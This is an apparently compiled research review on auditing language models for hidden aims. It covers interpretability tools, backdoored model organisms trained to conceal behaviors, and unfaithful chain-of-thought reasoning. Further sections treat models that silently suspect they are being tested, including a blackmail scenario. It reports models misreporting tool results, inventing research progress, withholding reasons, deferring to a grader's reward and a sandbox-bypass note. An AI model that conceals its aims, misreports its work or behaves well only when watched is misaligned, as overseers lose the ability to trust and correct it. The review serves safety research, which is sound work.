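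In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with the NLA and in under 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The paper calls the game a toy model of misalignment. In a typical successful run, the agent got the organism to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions throughout the answer and found one that called the behavior a known reward-model bias. Such mentions were most common at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

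The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It surfaced features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connects them, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' result.

The NLA also helped agents that could search all the training data. It did not help agents that could search only the pretraining corpus, because they often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. These agents did better than those with all the data, which assumed that the problem came from post-training and looked mainly there.

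The NLA's task was easier than a real audit because the researchers could use earlier work to choose which layer to read. That work had located a reward-model-bias feature just before the middle of the network, so they read a layer there. An NLA at a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to read.

The verbalizer also began as a copy of the organism, so its weights already contained information about the Oxford study. A description that mentions the study might come from those weights instead of the activation. The mentions cluster at one marker and disappear when the NLA reads a later layer, which counts against this as the whole explanation. The source may not matter to an auditor looking for leads, but it matters a lot for the stronger claim that the organism represents its aim while it writes a recipe.

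At a 13% success rate, ten independent runs would have a 75% chance of producing at least one success. The experiment's grader knew the right answer and could recognize a successful report, but a real auditor would have to work out which, if any, of ten conflicting reports was right.

### Fifty-six other organisms

All of this concerns one model. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy that outside researchers can study, but a single model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviors that include loyalty to Russian interests, a wish to make users emotionally attached and a bias against AI regulation.

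Each behavior exists in four versions. The researchers planted it with either documents that describe it or conversations that show it. They then trained the model not to confess, either by having it imitate cleaned-up answers or by using a stronger method that also penalized the original confessions. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

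With conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. With the best tools, it succeeded in 51.6% to 58.0%. These tools used a helper model to write many varied openings for the target model to continue, and they needed no access to activations. The five white-box tools, which read or change activations, had mixed effects that depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| How the behavior was planted | Training against confession | Success with white-box tools, on average |
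|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, against 40.2% with conversation alone |
| Conversations | Imitation | About 34%, within a point of conversation alone |
| Documents | Penalties for confessing | 3.5 points lower than conversation alone |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing | 3.8 points lower than conversation alone |

The white-box tools helped on the easiest kind of target. On the two kinds trained with penalties for confessing, the agent did slightly worse on average with the tools than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any kind. Steering the target toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent pursued those faults.

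Results on some individual targets were more favorable to white-box tools. On one target that resisted AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs by conversation and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it toward AI policy. Two of the methods without activation access succeeded in 15 of 16. No white-box tool helped with the model that praised only Anthropic researchers. When another tool made that model write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the planted behavior from that.

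The auditing agent was responsible for part of the autoencoder's weak result. On a model that cheats at programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent, and a more capable agent might narrow it. The autoencoder was also released publicly before these models existed, so it could not have learned from their training data. Bricken and colleagues' agents had also failed under that condition. AuditBench did not include NLAs, so its results don't show how much they would help on these models.

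### From planted aims to natural ones

Planted aims are easier to find in several ways than aims that arise on their own. The documents stated the reward-model organism's aim in plain words, and methods that make a model talk, including NLAs and prefilling, could draw on those words. An aim that grew out of millions of small rewards might never have been put into words. The planting also took place in a short phase at the end of training, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning leaves a small, readable trace in the activations. Auditors of organisms also know that there is something to find.

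Other differences make planted aims harder to find. The researchers trained these models to conceal their aims, even under attack, while a model with a natural aim might mention it if asked. A developer also has its own training records and earlier versions of the model, whereas the 2025 game forbade comparison with Anthropic's actual training corpora. Nobody knows which set of differences has the larger effect, so success rates on planted aims don't show whether natural aims would be easier or harder to find.

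They still show how little a failed search can prove. Suppose again that an auditor sees a 10% chance of a hidden aim, and that an honest model never triggers an alarm. If the search finds 13% of such aims, as the NLA agents did, a clean result lowers the chance to 8.8%. At the 22.2% average success rate across tools on AuditBench's hardest targets, the chance falls to 8.0%. At the 86.6% success rate of the best tool on the easiest targets, it falls to 1.5%. How much a clean result lowers the chance depends almost entirely on which model organisms the audited model resembles.

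The assumption about false alarms is also untested in these studies. Every AuditBench target has a planted flaw and the agent ends every run by reporting ten suspected flaws, so the benchmark can't measure how often it would report a flaw in a model without one. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models alongside three trained to sabotage Anthropic. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's audits would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage the company, though they had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything.

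## Circuit tracing of stated reasoning against internal computation

Several of the lie-detection studies used a model's chain of thought to determine what it believed. That works only if the written reasoning matches the computation behind the answer. Attribution graphs let researchers check this one prompt at a time. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used them to check Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic also used to build its reward-model organism.

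### Building an attribution graph

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of a model's neurons would be unreadable. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the neurons using 30 million features, few of them active at once. The transcoder reads the model's activations and predicts what the neurons will add to them, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs the activations it reads.

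Putting the transcoder in place of the neurons gives a replacement model that is easier to read but imperfect. For each prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the replacement departs from the original, and they reuse the original model's attention patterns, which determine the tokens its attention heads copy from. With those patterns fixed, the input to a feature t is, apart from a constant, a sum of contributions from earlier features, error terms and prompt tokens:

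input to t = Σ a_s · w_st

Here a_s is the activity of source s, and w_st is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. If a feature for Dallas has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature for Texas, it adds 2 to the Texas feature's input. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph. The researchers then delete the arrows that matter little to the output and manually group features with related meanings.

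The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, Lindsey and colleagues change groups of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made it answer "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a memorized shortcut alongside the two-step route through Texas.

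The researchers estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from those successes. Even in those cases, the graphs capture a small part of the computation. The method cannot interpret the error terms or explain why attention heads attend to one token over another. The cases below show that stated reasoning can differ from the computation, but not how often it does.

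### An addition problem

Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, going from "near 36" and "near 60" to a sum near 92. The other works out the last digit exactly, going from a number that ends in 6 and one that ends in 9 to a sum that ends in 5. Together they give 95.

The feature that combines 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic exercises, such as in a journal citation where the model has to infer the year of volume 36, which is 1995 because the journal's numbering counts from 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998.

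They then asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. A new graph, computed in that conversation, contained the same two paths. The reply is partly accurate, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 from memory, but the graph shows no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, while its circuits for adding developed separately because they produced correct sums.

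Haiku's reply inaccurately describes how it adds. To be concealing its method, Haiku would have to represent that method in a form it could report and leave it out because of what reporting it would reveal. Nothing suggests that Haiku represents the method in such a form.

This kind of error is only weak evidence against the default-alignment claim, because an assistant can be willing to explain itself and still lack the information to do so. But it weakens one source of support for the claim, the model's own explanations. If a model recommends a bank's funds and then cites low fees, it may be repeating the reasons people usually give for such recommendations, so its explanation could be wrong even if the model is sincere.

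### Three answers to harder math

Haiku explained its addition after giving the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so its written steps could be the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues compared one case where the steps were the calculation with two where they were not.

In the first case, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows it computing the square root of 64, as its written steps imply. In the second case, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the graph shows no sign of a calculation. The researchers call this bullshitting, in Frankfurt's sense. They can't rule out that their method missed a computation, such as a guess that favors values near 1 or −1, where cosines are most common.

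In the remaining case, Haiku had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user claimed to have calculated by hand that the answer was 4. The graph shows the model working backward from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's value for the cosine away from 0.8.

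They confirmed this by changing the answer the user suggested. On the cosine problem, Haiku's reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, it always found that the root of 64 was 8, despite some second-guessing. The test was necessary because the true cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so someone checking Haiku's value of 0.8 for the cosine with a calculator might have concluded that the model had rounded a real result.

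The worked steps look like an independent check to the user, but the model has only repeated the user's own number. This is a worse failure than a wrong account of addition, and a developer who wants honest answers would not intend it. However, the graph doesn't show that Haiku represented its steps as misleading, or why it attended to the user's number. The researchers also knew what they were looking for and had built the problem to produce it.

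### The sum that came out as 492

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed in automated audits that it sometimes ignored tool outputs that were wrong or surprising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such transcript. The user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem, whose answer is 491, with a code-execution tool. The auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy.

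According to the attribution graph, features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When the model wrote its final answer, it attended to both the tool's result and its own, but more strongly to its own. Descriptions from an NLA had already suggested this account, and the researchers used the graph to check it.

The NLA's explanations also referred to deception and incorrectness, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and did not plan to deceive. This inference depends partly on the absence of earlier mentions, but the NLA reads only one layer and is known to invent details, so it could have missed an earlier plan. The system prompt also described tool outputs as hidden from the user for security reasons, yet told the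 model to report results accurately. The model may have omitted the 492 because it was trying to keep tool outputs hidden.

The reply gave the correct sum, 491, but it would have left a user who wanted to know whether the code worked with a false belief. If the NLA's descriptions are right, the model's activations represented a conflict that its reply left out, so its internal state and its words did not match, even without a plan.

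### Hints that the reasoning omits

Researchers can also look for such omissions without examining a model's internals. In April 2025, Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, both now old models, test questions with hints about the answer and checked whether their reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed their choices. Claude mentioned them 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek 39%, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. When Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications and did not mention using the hints.

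Results like these supported the argument of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated chain of thought as a way to interpret models. It recommended checking the written steps against model internals, for example by activation patching. Chen, Plaat and van Stein ran such a test on two small models solving math problems. They copied a few features from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. This made the correct answer more probable in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one.

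*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), which appeared at the ACL language-technology conference in 2026, is the main reply to the hint experiments. It argues that a reasoning text can leave out a hint and still be part of how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava gave three small open models multi-step questions with one of three hints: a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking an option. At least 80% of the reasoning texts that followed a hint did not mention it, in line with earlier studies.

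They then ran other tests on the same texts. In one, they replaced the reasoning with three dots and classed it as faithful if the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to forget individual steps and checked whether the answer changed. For some models, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful texts passed one of these tests.

Their most informative test separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given the question x and the written reasoning c. Let x_h be the question with the hint, and c_h the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it.

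direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The direct effect is how much adding the hint changes the probability of the hinted answer when the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is how much that probability changes when the hint is left out but the original reasoning is replaced with the reasoning the hint produced. Suppose the probability is 0.10 with neither the hint nor the new reasoning, 0.25 with only the hint, and 0.35 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.15 and the indirect effect 0.25, so more of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning.

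With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was positive for all three models on every dataset, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. With the metadata hint, the direct effect generally dominated, which fits the view that the model already had its answer and wrote a justification for it. With the black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger.

This shows that written steps can affect the answer, but not that they show where it came from. In Haiku's cosine problem, once the model has written 0.8, multiplying by 5 gives 4, so the written step would probably have a large indirect effect on the answer. A reader would still not know that the model had derived 0.8 from the user's answer of 4.

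Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many omissions come from compression, since a short text can't list every influence. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k hint-following texts mentions the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance approached 0.9 at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. With the other two kinds of hint, it barely rose for any of the three models.

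However, the measure overstates how often the models mention the hint. If only 10% of a model's texts mention it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is about 81%, but someone who reads a single text will see no mention nine times in ten. Another weakness, which Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge, is that the language model they used to detect mentions found only 31% of them. Two of their alternative tests gave the same results on a stricter set of texts that contained no hint words.

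Omissions matter because developers use the chain of thought to supervise agents. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. The checker missed 19% of the records with a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many records these figures cover or why the checker got worse, and related models may miss the same problems. In other tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors catch problems that the actions alone did not reveal.

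### Steps that models leave unwritten

The hint experiments detect an omission only when researchers planted the thing omitted. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a more general way to read unwritten steps, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens is a refinement of the logit lens, which treats every layer as if it used the same coordinates. The new lens first translates the activation h at layer l with a matrix J_l:

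J_l = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_l

lens(h_l) = softmax(W · Norm(J_l · h_l))

The derivative measures how a small change at layer l would affect the final layer, at the same token or a later one. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. The J-space is the set of activations that can be formed by combining a few of these word directions.

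On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the hidden step gave the intended new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the hidden step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, which suggests that the model used the step to work out the answer.

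Models can also do a calculation internally while writing something unrelated. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". A model would need this ability to conceal its reasoning, although here it was following an instruction.

Chain of thought seems to replace some of this silent work. Researchers deleted the ten strongest word directions at each token across a band of layers. Anthropic reports in a summary that Claude still interacted normally but lost its higher-order functions. Heavy deletion brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions. On school math problems, the model did much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This is mildly reassuring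 for monitoring, since the model does some of the work in its written steps when a problem is too long to solve silently. None of these experiments measures how much reasoning newer models leave out in ordinary use.

In two Anthropic audits, the lens showed information that the model represented internally but left out of its reply. In one, which resembles the 491 case, Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value without saying so. The lens showed "hiding" at the tool call, before the wrong output came back, and "secret" just after. Gurnee and colleagues attribute "hiding" to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private. "Secret" may have the same source, or it may reflect an intention to keep the replacement quiet. Because "secret" appeared before the reply, it is harder to reconcile with the view that the model merely registers a discrepancy as it answers.

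In the other audit, Opus 4.5 chose to look up recent interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented search results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported made-up research progress. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at the fake results, so the model had apparently recognized an attempt to manipulate it. It represented this in a form it could have reported, but it didn't tell the user. Its silence may have been caution, but that doesn't explain the invented progress.

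Some processing happens outside the J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 had to state the length of a line of text, the count appeared in the lens, and swapping it changed the reply. When the model only had to continue the text and break lines at the right width, the count didn't appear, and the same swap had no effect. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practiced misaligned behavior might also run outside the J-space. The lens also covers only concepts that can be expressed as a single token.

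One of their training experiments supports a closer link between words and computation. They trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behavior also improved in the same situations without an interruption, and deleting the new word directions largely undid the improvement. What a model is ready to say about its conduct can therefore influence that conduct.

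### A reason the model had learned to withhold

Concealment is far more direct evidence against the default-alignment claim than a mistaken explanation is, because a model that withholds its reasons is acting against developers who want to know them. In the clearest example, Anthropic deliberately trained a model organism to exploit supposed reward-model mistakes and not to admit it. Lindsey and colleagues traced how this aim affected the organism's answers, using a transcoder trained on its pretraining text, which described those mistakes.

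One feature for the reward model's mistakes was active in all 100 short chats tested, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the chat format. Suppressing the reward-model features cut the probability that the organism began its usual verse about the poem from about 48% to 12%. After a list of law schools, the organism usually urged the user either to call 911 if they saw a crime or to vote. The same suppression lowered the 911 advice from 42% of samples to 6%, and the voting advice from 56% to zero. The sparse autoencoder in the original audit had shown only that the aim was readable in ordinary chats, while these interventions show that the features also drove behavior.

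When the model organism recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, most of the answer in the attribution graph came from general cooking features, so training had also built a habit separate from the aim. But suppressing the reward-model features still changed the recommendation to vegetables.

The tracing was easier because the researchers knew the aim and already had features for it. They warn that their method would probably miss many safety-relevant computations in an unfamiliar model. They write that finding nothing wrong would justify only very modestly reducing the suspicion that the model is dangerous.

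## Unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude models

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model in a simulated company learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to retire it and is having an affair. The test measures whether the model blackmails him to stay in service. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 chooses not to, and its written reasoning never mentions a test. But a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models that turns activations into text, described Claude's internal state as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

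If Opus 4.6 took the scene for a test, its restraint is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real Kyle. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 90% chance that a model behaves well everywhere, and a 10% chance that it behaves well when it suspects a test but otherwise misbehaves in a fifth of tempting situations. Either way, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, so any number of clean transcripts from those cases leaves the 10% unchanged. Ten clean transcripts in which the model did not suspect a test would lower it to about 1.2%. The auditor therefore needs to know in which transcripts the model suspected a test. The model's written reasoning identifies only some of these, because models often omit what influenced their behavior.

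### Fifty tokens per transcript

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often Opus 4.6 has such suspicions on seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. A grader model then flagged descriptions that referred to a test, but not those that only described the look of the task. For example, it had to flag "this is a safety evaluation context" but not a remark about an Indian chemistry exam format. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if it had at least one flagged description. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

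On 10 of the 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced suspicion. It voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test. For comparison, the grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions from inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat this 4% as an approximate noise floor.

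The floor is a rough estimate because two in 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% can't be distinguished from ordinary work. Counting a transcript as aware when one of its 50 descriptions is flagged also magnifies small errors. If the method wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, about 5% of transcripts would wrongly count as aware. The count of ten evaluations is therefore less important than whether the readings rise and fall when they should.

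### Three checks on the readings

Because nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied conditions that should raise or lower that belief and checked whether the NLA readings changed accordingly.

The first check compared evaluations with real use. Readings were low on real traffic, including requests Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as jailbreak attempts, which superficially resemble safety tests.

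The second check was to steer the model with a direction computed from two matched prompts, one saying that the model is being tested and one not mentioning testing. Adding the direction raised the readings on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it lowered them, even on knowledge tests where the model never voiced suspicion.

For the third check, Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a GPQA question about identifying a compound from its spectrum became a chatty message from a chemist who had just made the compound. In all eleven evaluations, readings on the rewritten prompts were equal to or lower than those on the originals, although several differences were within the noise.

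The steering check is the least independent of the three. The researchers put a signal for "testing" into the activations, and the NLA read it out again, which doesn't show that the model forms the belief by itself. The other two checks use natural inputs, but the model might represent a text as benchmark-like without treating its situation as a test, just as a person can recognize the format of an exam question without concluding that they are sitting an exam. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues claim only that the readings move in the right direction. A reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

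### Suspicion that the NLA missed

On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected less awareness than the model had openly voiced. Sampling explains part of this gap, because the model voices its suspicion in only a small stretch of a response that runs to thousands of tokens. If that stretch took up 50 of 5,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would miss it entirely about 60% of the time. However, the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the voiced suspicion showed no awareness either, so denser sampling would not fix the problem.

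A method that misses suspicion the model has just written down probably also misses some that the model does not write down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong post, makes a related complaint about Anthropic's report on a later model, arguing that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that evaluators drawn largely from one model family may agree because they share assumptions.

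### The 29% figure for Mythos Preview

With each major model, Anthropic publishes a system card, a long report on the model's capabilities and safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April, states that in "about 29% of transcripts" from the main behavioral tests, the model privately considers whether it is being tested. The detailed results show that this number depends on what counts as a transcript.

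The tests are automated audits in which the investigator model may rewind or restart a conversation many times. Anthropic removed the scenarios that mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then applied the verbalizer, the first half of an NLA, to one token per turn. That token is the colon after "Assistant", where the model being tested often stores information about its coming reply.

| Unit | Result |
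|---|---|
| Single turns | 7.6% showed awareness, silent or voiced; 9.4% were ambiguous; 83.0% showed none |
| Separate conversations | 71.3% showed no silent awareness, so 28.7% showed some |
| Whole investigations, with many conversations each | A majority showed some awareness |

The 29% matches the count of separate conversations. The majority figure for whole investigations is partly an artifact, because some investigations end with a debriefing that openly discusses evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, divides the 7.6% of turns into 6.5% with only silent awareness, 0.8% with only voiced awareness and 0.3% with both. Longer conversations have more turns that could be flagged. If 6.8% of turns showed silent awareness independently, about 30% of five-turn conversations would show it at least once.

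As a control, Anthropic read about 2,700 turns from 465 internal coding sessions and found silent awareness in seven (roughly 0.3%). The gap between this and the audit rate is too large to be noise of the kind seen with Opus 4.6. But the coding sessions are mostly low-stakes, and Anthropic notes that false suspicion of being evaluated could be more common in high-stakes real use.

In one of the audits, Mythos Preview played a virtual assistant at a credit union. A user asked to add a beneficiary to their accounts and dropped hints that suggested suicidal thoughts. The model gently offered crisis-line resources, and its written reasoning discussed a person who might be in distress. The verbalizer described the same exchange as an "AI safety test scenario". The reply was appropriate whether the model believed it was talking to a real user or being tested, so we can't tell from this transcript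 whether the suspicion had any effect.

Anthropic considers a 29% rate of silent awareness low enough that, together with its other evidence, it has a reasonably comprehensive understanding of how the model behaves in unusual cases. But the awareness was especially common in scenarios about self-preservation under threat of shutdown, agents with great autonomy in high-stakes situations, and agents that stumble on unethical or dangerous information. These scenarios are the most likely to expose a hidden aim, so the 71% of conversations without silent awareness may include few in which a badly motivated model would have had reason to misbehave. Anthropic saw no obvious difference between the model's scores on these scenarios and on others, which is some reassurance. Comparing runs of the same scenario with and without silent awareness would be more informative.

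### Three measures of the same thing

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, compares three ways of measuring awareness on the same audits. The first is the share of 300 sampled tokens whose NLA descriptions indicate awareness. The second combines scores along three directions in the activations. For the third, the model answers a follow-up question by rating from 0 to 1 how likely it is that the preceding conversation was synthetic.

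All three measures were higher overall for audits than for real sessions, and all three rose with how suspicious a scenario looked to another model. But the measures correlated only weakly with one another. On audits that Anthropic built from real coding sessions, the directions scored close to their level on real sessions, while the NLA and the follow-up question still showed markedly more awareness than on real sessions. Anthropic suggests that the measures may capture different kinds of awareness, or that some or all of them are noisy or flawed.

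The follow-up question is also imperfect, because it may lead a model to a conclusion about whether a conversation was a test that it had not reached while replying. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a strategically deceptive model could answer dishonestly. Because there is no agreed measure and studies use different sampling rules, the published rates can't be compared to show a trend across models.

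Making tests more realistic may also reach a limit. In one Mythos 5 audit, the model finds a note from an earlier copy of itself explaining how to bypass the security of its sandbox, the isolated computer it works on. If the model found such a note in real use, it might suspect a test there too, and the audit would then represent real use fairly well. Anthropic can't check this because it lacks comparable high-stakes transcripts from deployment.

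### Suppressing the representation

A more direct experiment is to suppress the model's internal representation of a test and see whether misbehavior increases. Researchers do this by subtracting a steering vector from the activations at every layer while the model works. A steering strength α of 1 corresponds to the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) already includes this experiment, run on honeypots (scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave) and on multi-turn audits. Anthropic repeated it for Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and found "modest increases" in some kinds of misaligned behavior. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's card, Zvi Mowshowitz took the result to mean that the model misbehaves less when it thinks it is being evaluated. He agreed with Anthropic that this was not distorting the evaluations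 much, but added the qualifier "yet."

The table compares the two Mythos experiments. In both, the controls were directions from sentence pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Directions suppressed | Recognizing a test; being under monitoring; acting differently when observed | Testing as opposed to conversation; being under monitoring; acting differently when observed |
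| Strength α | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Voiced suspicion | Fell | Fell clearly with one direction, "acting differently when observed" |
| Largest rises in misbehavior | Cooperation with misuse | Accepting authorization it couldn't verify; bypassing approval steps |
| Self-preservation and power-seeking | Limited change | Low in every condition |
| Effect of control directions on misbehavior | Small or not significant | Comparable to or smaller than that of the strongest test-related direction |

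Anthropic describes the increase in Mythos Preview's misbehavior when evaluation awareness was suppressed as moderate. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without suppression. Average scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The experiment used an early version of the model. Anthropic also ran an audit with awareness suppressed during a 24-hour review before allowing an early version into its internal coding tools. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals.

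Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on 200 scenarios, chosen to include more in which the model tends to voice suspicion. This choice should make an effect of awareness easier to detect. The effects were still less consistent than in Mythos Preview, but the push was only a tenth as strong on the stated scale, so the difference does not show that Mythos 5 depends less on awareness of being tested.

### Why misbehavior rose

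On the most worrying interpretation, the models behave well partly because they believe someone is checking. Some Mythos 5 transcripts fit this interpretation. In those with the largest effects, the model often identified a relevant concern in its chain of thought, then went ahead anyway or left the concern out of its answer. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may contribute more to acting on a concern than to noticing it. A model that acts on its concerns only when it believes it is being evaluated is not aligned in the sense that default alignment claims.

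The control directions weaken this interpretation. Suppose misbehavior scores 1.5 without steering, 1.9 with the strongest test-related direction suppressed, and up to 1.8 with a control direction suppressed. Then only 0.1 of the 0.4 increase exceeds what suppressing a control direction can produce. Anthropic's result for Mythos 5 may follow this pattern, although suppressing the strongest direction clearly reduced how often the model voiced suspicion, while suppressing the controls did not consistently change it.

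The directions also represent more than awareness of tests. Anthropic cites work by Aranguri and Bloom which found that the direction contrasting testing with conversation may also make a model friendlier and more conversational, and Anthropic's internal experiments support this. The direction for acting differently when observed comes from prompts about agents that behave one way in public and another in private, so it may represent duplicity as well as observation.

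Suppression may also remove useful wariness. In one Mythos Preview audit, a user of a fictional darknet marketplace tried to get the model to buy weapons-grade uranium, and the model refused. The verbalizer described a "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". Recognizing a test and recognizing manipulation seem to overlap here, so a less suspicious model could also become more gullible with real users. Cooperation with misuse and acceptance of unverified authorization increased most, as one would expect from a gullible model. Power-seeking and self-preservation, which should have increased if the model had a concealed aim, barely changed. Gullibility can't explain everything, because the suppressed Mythos 5 often noticed the problem and proceeded.

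The absence of power-seeking is limited evidence because subtracting a few directions does not remove all the information that distinguishes tests from real use, and a model could still rely on the rest. The first section's bound on how differently a model can behave in tests depends on all the information in its input, and suppression removes an unknown share of it.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse in tests. In one biosecurity test, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5 justified its help partly by noting that the task looked like an evaluation. Without that belief it might have refused, so the test may have made its behavior look worse than it would be in real use. Researchers have to measure separately, for each kind of behavior, whether awareness makes it better or worse.

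### Playing to a grader

A model's representation of how a grader will score its answer can also measurably change its behavior. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt containing a line of code that rewards even numbers, followed by a user request for a random odd number. The model always gave an odd number when the line was absent, but when it was present, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The NLA descriptions indicated that the model knew which numbers earned the reward and suspected an alignment test.

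The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty, and turned the edit into a steering vector. Adding this vector at a single token made the model give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did. The unspoken representation therefore influenced the answer. However, the behavior varied with small details of the prompt and did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

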